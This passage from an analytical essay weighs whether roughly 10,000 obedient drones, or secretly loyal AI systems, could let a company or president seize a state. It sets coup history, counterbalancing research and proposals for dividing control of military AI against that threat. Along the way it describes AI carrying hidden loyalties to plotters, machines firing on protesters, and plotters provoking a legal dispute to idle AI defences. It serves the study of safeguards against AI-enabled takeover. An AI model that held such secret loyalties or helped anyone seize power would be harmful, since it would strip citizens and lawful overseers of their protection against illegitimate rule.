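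Wiblin suggested, and Davidson agreed, that an alliance with a president could solve this problem. The company would supply the machines and the president would supply the authority, but then outsiders would no longer be defeating a state. Forethought also considers it riskier and less plausible for an executive to build a secret army directly than to build up a huge industrial base first. An executive with that industrial base could probably make far more than 10,000 drones, so the low figure matters most if the army is built directly, which Forethought considers less plausible.

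If the army fights, 10,000 drones are very few. Suppose each of the 3,200 hits puts one soldier out of action, which is generous because several drones may hit the same target. The attackers would have disabled 16% of a garrison of 20,000, or 0.25% of the active American armed forces, and would have no drones left. Ukraine's drones hit 250 times as many targets in about half a year without making Russia give up. A government surprised in peacetime would be more fragile than an army at war, but once loyal troops had organised, the attackers would need more drones every day.

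### Obedient machines and protesters

Davidson said on 80,000 Hours that a coup in the United States today would cause uproar and bring the country to a halt, and that automating the military alone would not prevent it. But he thinks the new rulers could overcome the uproar, partly because human soldiers are very reluctant to shoot civilians, whereas machines built to follow instructions "will just fire". On AXRP he described a milder version, in which a president orders drones to make protesters go home, probably without shooting everyone.

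Davidson's reply holds only if the army and police are automated, though the economy need not be. The machines must be able to act without crews who could refuse orders, and to deal with a crowd, which today's machines have hardly done. Obedient machines would have removed the main obstacle Yoon met in Seoul, so the reply is strong against resistance that depends on soldiers' reluctance.

The claim is weaker if much of the army is still human, because shooting protesters could turn units that have not yet taken a side against the new rulers, as it did in Madagascar. The rulers would then need enough machines to deter those units as well as the protesters.

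A force of 10,000 drones would also be small for a country the size of the United States, with one drone for every 34,000 residents. At the disputed ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people, holding the country would take 6.8 million of them, 680 times the number of drones. One drone might disperse a crowd more effectively than one soldier, but protests in dozens of cities could still spread the drones very thin.

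*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator with a much larger force, an automated army and police that follow orders with total loyalty and suppress uprisings. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that rulers could not rely on such loyalty, because machines can only simulate virtues such as sacrifice and honour, and autonomous AI could break the law and undermine the regime that deployed it. The point about virtues is not very convincing, because a drone could follow an order to clear a square without believing in the ruler's cause. Unpredictability is a more serious concern, because a ruler who had dismissed his human guards would have nobody to protect him if the machines failed or someone else gained control of them.

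### Automated labour and strikes

Davidson's reply about strikes requires much more automation. He argues that if AI and robots could do the work of the wider economy, strikes would not matter to the new rulers. Forethought likewise suggests that AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

Replacing everyone who refused to work for Kapp in Berlin would have meant filling many different jobs. AI could do much of the office work without robots, but maintaining a power grid takes machines that can repair equipment in unfamiliar places. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with large-scale production, but says robots must improve significantly before they can match people at every task.

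Automation would not have solved all of Kapp's problems. The central bank refused him money because he lacked an authorised signature. Replacing the bank's officials with machines would not have helped unless Kapp also controlled the rules about whose orders the machines accepted. So who controls the AI systems already in banks and ministries could matter as much as how many workers those systems could replace.

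Davidson also suggested that the rulers could force people to work. He told 80,000 Hours that "a million drones" might follow individuals and make sure they did their jobs. This would require less automation of the economy, but it would need very capable surveillance and 100 times as many drones as his figure for the coup. Even a million drones would be only one for every 340 Americans. Wiblin added that people might go back to work anyway if resistance seemed hopeless. That is plausible and resembles how local officials have often kept working under an occupier.

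Davidson's replies assume a far more automated society than his figure of 10,000 suggests. If robots could already replace most soldiers and workers, whoever controlled them would have millions of machines, and the minimum number of drones needed to seize power would hardly matter. If robots couldn't yet do this, a group with 10,000 drones might capture the government quarter and then face the resistance that defeated Kapp. There could also be a period in between when the army was largely automated but the economy was not, and protests might then fail while strikes still worked.

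### How far history supports the number

One way to test the figure is to apply the ratios from past coups to the 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces:

| Case | Seizing force compared with the whole army | Same share of 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia 1980 | About 1 to 300 or 350 | 3,700 to 4,300 |
| Turkey 2016, failed | About 1 to 67 | 20,000 |
| Suriname 1980 | About 1 to 40 or 50 | 26,000 to 33,000 |
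| Togo 1963 | 1 to 8, up to 1 to 4 | 160,000 to 325,000 |

Davidson's figure of 10,000 drones, a ratio of 1 to 130, is within this range, but so is almost any number between 4,000 and 300,000. The failed attempt in Turkey used a larger share of the army than the successful one in Liberia. We can't tell from ratios like these whether 10,000 drones would be enough, and studying more coups of the same kind wouldn't help.

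The historical cases support the reasoning behind the figure. A force seizing power does not have to defeat an army that stays in its barracks, and forces much smaller than 10,000 have overthrown governments. But those forces consisted of people, who could guard a door, arrest a minister and show other soldiers that some of their comrades had changed sides. Most of these forces also belonged to the army or had a local leader whom officials could obey, and none succeeded in a rich, long-established democracy.

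Several past attempts to seize power failed largely because soldiers would not carry out their orders, which gives some support to the idea that a head of state could seize further power with a modest number of obedient machines. History gives much less support to the idea that a company could seize power with 10,000 drones of its own. The company would need the army to hold back long enough for it to govern, and there is no recorded case of a purely private force persuading the army of a large state to do that without a local politician to put in power.

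## Rules that raise the force required

A small force can usually seize a state only if the army stands aside. Governments have long tried to make this less likely by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed bodies under separate commands so they can check one another. A ruler might add a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia to the regular army. In a 2020 Hamilton College interview, *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that these forces must report to the government independently of the army's chain of command. They also need access to the places that plotters try to capture.

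### Why several forces are harder to neutralise than one

Suppose plotters need 50 people to neutralise an army's headquarters, and have an 80% chance of succeeding if the plot stays secret. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it, the plot has a 61% chance of staying secret, so the overall chance of success is about 48%.

Suppose the government has three separate forces, and neutralising each takes a different 50 people. A plot with 150 members stays secret only 22% of the time. If it does stay secret, the chance of neutralising all three forces is 51%, so the overall chance of success falls to 11%.

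The calculation assumes that the three forces react independently. If all three commanders believe the same broadcast, the plotters may neutralise all three forces at once, and the extra forces will help much less.

Separate forces may also have different reasons to fight. Members of a presidential guard can expect new rulers to demote them or disband the guard, so they may resist even when the plotters seem to be winning, as Krahn soldiers did in Liberia in 1985.

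### De Bruin's evidence

De Bruin tested these ideas in her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to compile data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The data cover each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment, so she could identify the forces that could plausibly stop a coup. Many earlier studies had concentrated on rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, but De Bruin also included those who fell.

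She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she also studied 16 attempts closely, 12 of which failed, and resistance by the other forces explained the outcomes much better than the plotters' difficulty in coordinating. The army's strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing or coup success, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Presidential guards, by the earlier estimate, cut the plotters' chance of success from about 58% to 42%, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

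Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, however. De Bruin's article *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. She attributes this to officers' resentment of a rival force. But rulers may also create new forces because they already suspect a plot, and The Strategy Bridge reports that she could not rule this out.

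The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies fit this pattern only partly. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers stayed in power, while Mali's ruler created a militia and lost power. But Ghana's President Nkrumah created a presidential guard and also lost power.

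Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Coup-proofing* (Jin 2024) describes an earlier study in which the number of effective ground forces had no significant relationship with coups, but paramilitary forces were associated with fewer attempts and successes. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who worked on the large statistical study by Gassebner and colleagues, is unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He accepts that De Bruin's findings on attempts agree with his own, but wants to know whether her result on success holds with other measures of counterbalancing.

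### The risk of civil war

A force that resists a coup can turn a quick takeover into a war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes one more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

Counterbalancing can also make rebellions more likely. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, studied 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 and estimated the yearly risk of a new armed conflict beginning. He counted conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so many were much smaller than what people usually call a civil war.

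| Effective ground forces | Risk of a new conflict in a year | Risk over ten years, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

The last column is a simple extrapolation from Powell's yearly estimates. Those estimates are uncertain because the effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level in some versions of his analysis. Governments that expect a rebellion may also create more forces, which would make counterbalancing look more harmful than it is.

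Powell's explanation is that rulers who fear a coup weaken the army they need to fight rebels. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens gave modern weapons and Cuban advisers to a separate security unit and eventually disarmed the regular army. He held power for seventeen years, but Powell thinks his methods left the country vulnerable to a later rebellion. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, President Mobutu kept his best-trained troops out of the fighting while the regular army lost.

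Neither Powell nor De Bruin offers much evidence about rich, long-established democracies. De Bruin writes that her book concerns countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States, and that it does not cover self-coups. A counterweight could make a self-coup easier, because presidential guards usually answer to the president. Yoon's guards helped him resist arrest. To guard against a self-coup, a country has to divide control in a way the head of state can't override.

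### Dividing control of machines

Forethought proposes two rules that resemble counterbalancing. First, no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or would need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Second, the military should use AI from several independent providers, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI could not spread to the whole force.

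Davidson told AXRP that AI systems from two companies could check each other for secret loyalties and share control of each robot. One company's system would operate the robot, and the other's could shut it down. This would make robots much harder to hijack but easier to disable. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the plotters. The plotters could make the robot attack only if both systems were loyal to them, a chance of 0.25%. But they could stop it from defending the government if at least one was, a chance of almost 10%.

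The two systems may not be independent in practice. Forethought warns that if one company's AI becomes much better at military research, it may design most military systems and reuse the same software in them. Buying robots from five manufacturers would then provide little protection.

Machines also lack one motive that De Bruin's counterweights have for resisting a coup. Members of a presidential guard fight partly because they fear for their jobs and lives. A drone fleet under separate command would not necessarily oppose another fleet that took part in a coup, so its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should.

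### How strict should the limit be?

To apply the rule about individual control, officials need an estimate of how many machines are enough for a coup. Suppose a country has a million military machines and wants any coup to require at least five people who direct them. Each person could then direct at most a fifth of the estimated minimum:

| Estimated minimum for a coup | Limit per person | Separate commands needed |
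|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 |

Lowering the estimate from 100,000 to Davidson's figure of 10,000 makes the limit ten times stricter. At an estimate of 1,000, one person could direct only 200 machines, about as many as the Chinese military reportedly demonstrated under a single operator in 2026. An officer commanding two such operators would break the rule.

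We can't tell from the historical record which row is right. If officials choose an estimate that is too low, they make it harder to concentrate forces in a war, but one that is too high may leave one general with enough machines to seize the government. A country with little fear of invasion could reasonably accept a strict limit, while one facing a stronger neighbour might not.

A fixed number would also go out of date as machines improved, and it would not account for what the other machines do. If a loyal tenth of the force could seize power while the rest stayed inactive, as Davidson supposes, the limit should be a share well below 10%. Officials would also have to count people who control machines indirectly, such as an engineer who can change the software on all of them.

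A numerical limit is especially hard to apply to a president who is commander-in-chief of the whole force. Requiring several approvals suits this case better, but only if the machines will not carry out orders that lack them. The law required Yoon to consult his cabinet before declaring martial law, and he bypassed some of its members.

### What machines should do in a constitutional crisis

Even with divided control, designers must choose how military AI should behave when people disagree about who is entitled to give it orders. It could refuse unlawful orders, stay inactive, or actively defend the legal order. The effects depend on who is trying to seize power:

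| Rule for the machines | A president sends them against parliament | Outsiders attack the government |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unlawful orders | They refuse, if they recognise the order as unlawful | They fight if a lawful commander can still give orders |
| Stay inactive | They do not help the president | They do not help the government |
| Defend the legal order | They protect parliament, by force if necessary | They fight without waiting for orders |

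**Refusing unlawful orders** is the rule closest to what democracies expect of soldiers. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but admits that nobody has worked out how they should interpret it when it is ambiguous and the parties make contradictory claims. After Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office, but a robot outside parliament would have had to decide that night whether his orders were lawful.

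On AXRP, Davidson suggested that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. He specified good faith because the judges themselves might support a coup. Some actions that help a coup may be legal. Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, which it thinks may need a separate ban.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the opposite concern, that machines might follow the law too strictly. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, which an army that never tolerated illegality might have prevented. Davidson conceded that even a nuanced rule could lock in too much of today's law.

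If machines had to stay inactive during a constitutional dispute, they would not have to decide who was right, and would not kill anyone because of a legal mistake. This rule would work well against a president who depended on them. But plotters with their own force usually want the rest of the army to do nothing, and the rule would guarantee that the machines did nothing. Plotters might create a constitutional dispute on purpose to switch off the government's defences. The rule is therefore safer in a country that still has enough human soldiers to defend it.

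**Defending the legal order.** Machines under this rule would resist a coup without waiting for orders, which De Bruin found effective in human counterweights, and plotters could not stop them by capturing the president. But an error would be far more dangerous than under the other rules. A system that wrongly concluded that a coup was under way might attack the lawful government, and someone might deliberately deceive it into doing so. If two groups of machines disagreed about who the lawful government was, they could start a civil war.

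A narrower version would reduce these risks. Machines already guarding parliament could keep guarding it during a crisis and refuse orders to enter the chamber or remove its members, but they would not hunt for plotters elsewhere. They would give less protection against a large attack, but would need to recognise only a few forbidden acts instead of deciding who should govern.

Davidson does not think designers can avoid the choice once a country has automated its army. He suggested telling AI to be wise in such a crisis and to balance everyone's interests. He hoped this would be "an improvement on the status quo", in which chance and power decide the outcome.

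Well-designed machines might resist a coup better than soldiers. Soldiers often wait because they do not know what other units will do. If everyone knew from public tests that the machines would refuse to join a coup, plotters could not win by making it seem that other units had already joined. But Davidson's instruction to be wise is much harder to test than a list of forbidden acts, so it might not create that confidence. And if all the machines used the same software, one flaw could make them all fail at once.

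### Policies in 2026

American policy in 2026 has mostly aimed to adopt military AI faster and manage it more centrally. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, who would report directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

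In September, Hegseth announced a larger change, a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Setting up such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

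This does not necessarily conflict with Forethought's first rule. The command's stated mission includes working with industry to build and sustain unmanned forces, and a general can buy and prepare drones without being able to order all of them into action. Whether one person could misuse them will depend on who can give them orders, who can change their software and whose approval they require. But the plan removes some of the separation that counterbalancing relies on, so these details matter more than they did when the drones were scattered.

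The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That requirement does not limit how many machines one person can direct. A general who sent 10,000 drones to surround Congress would be exercising human judgement, although other laws forbid such an order. Officials who wanted to add a limit would have to decide what it covered. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update and that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

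In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, the AI developer Anthropic notes that people seizing power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might. Such refusals would preserve some of the protection that a country loses when machines replace people, but only if plotters could not use another company's model and Anthropic's leaders could not secretly remove the rule. Forethought therefore recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using versions of a model without its safeguards.
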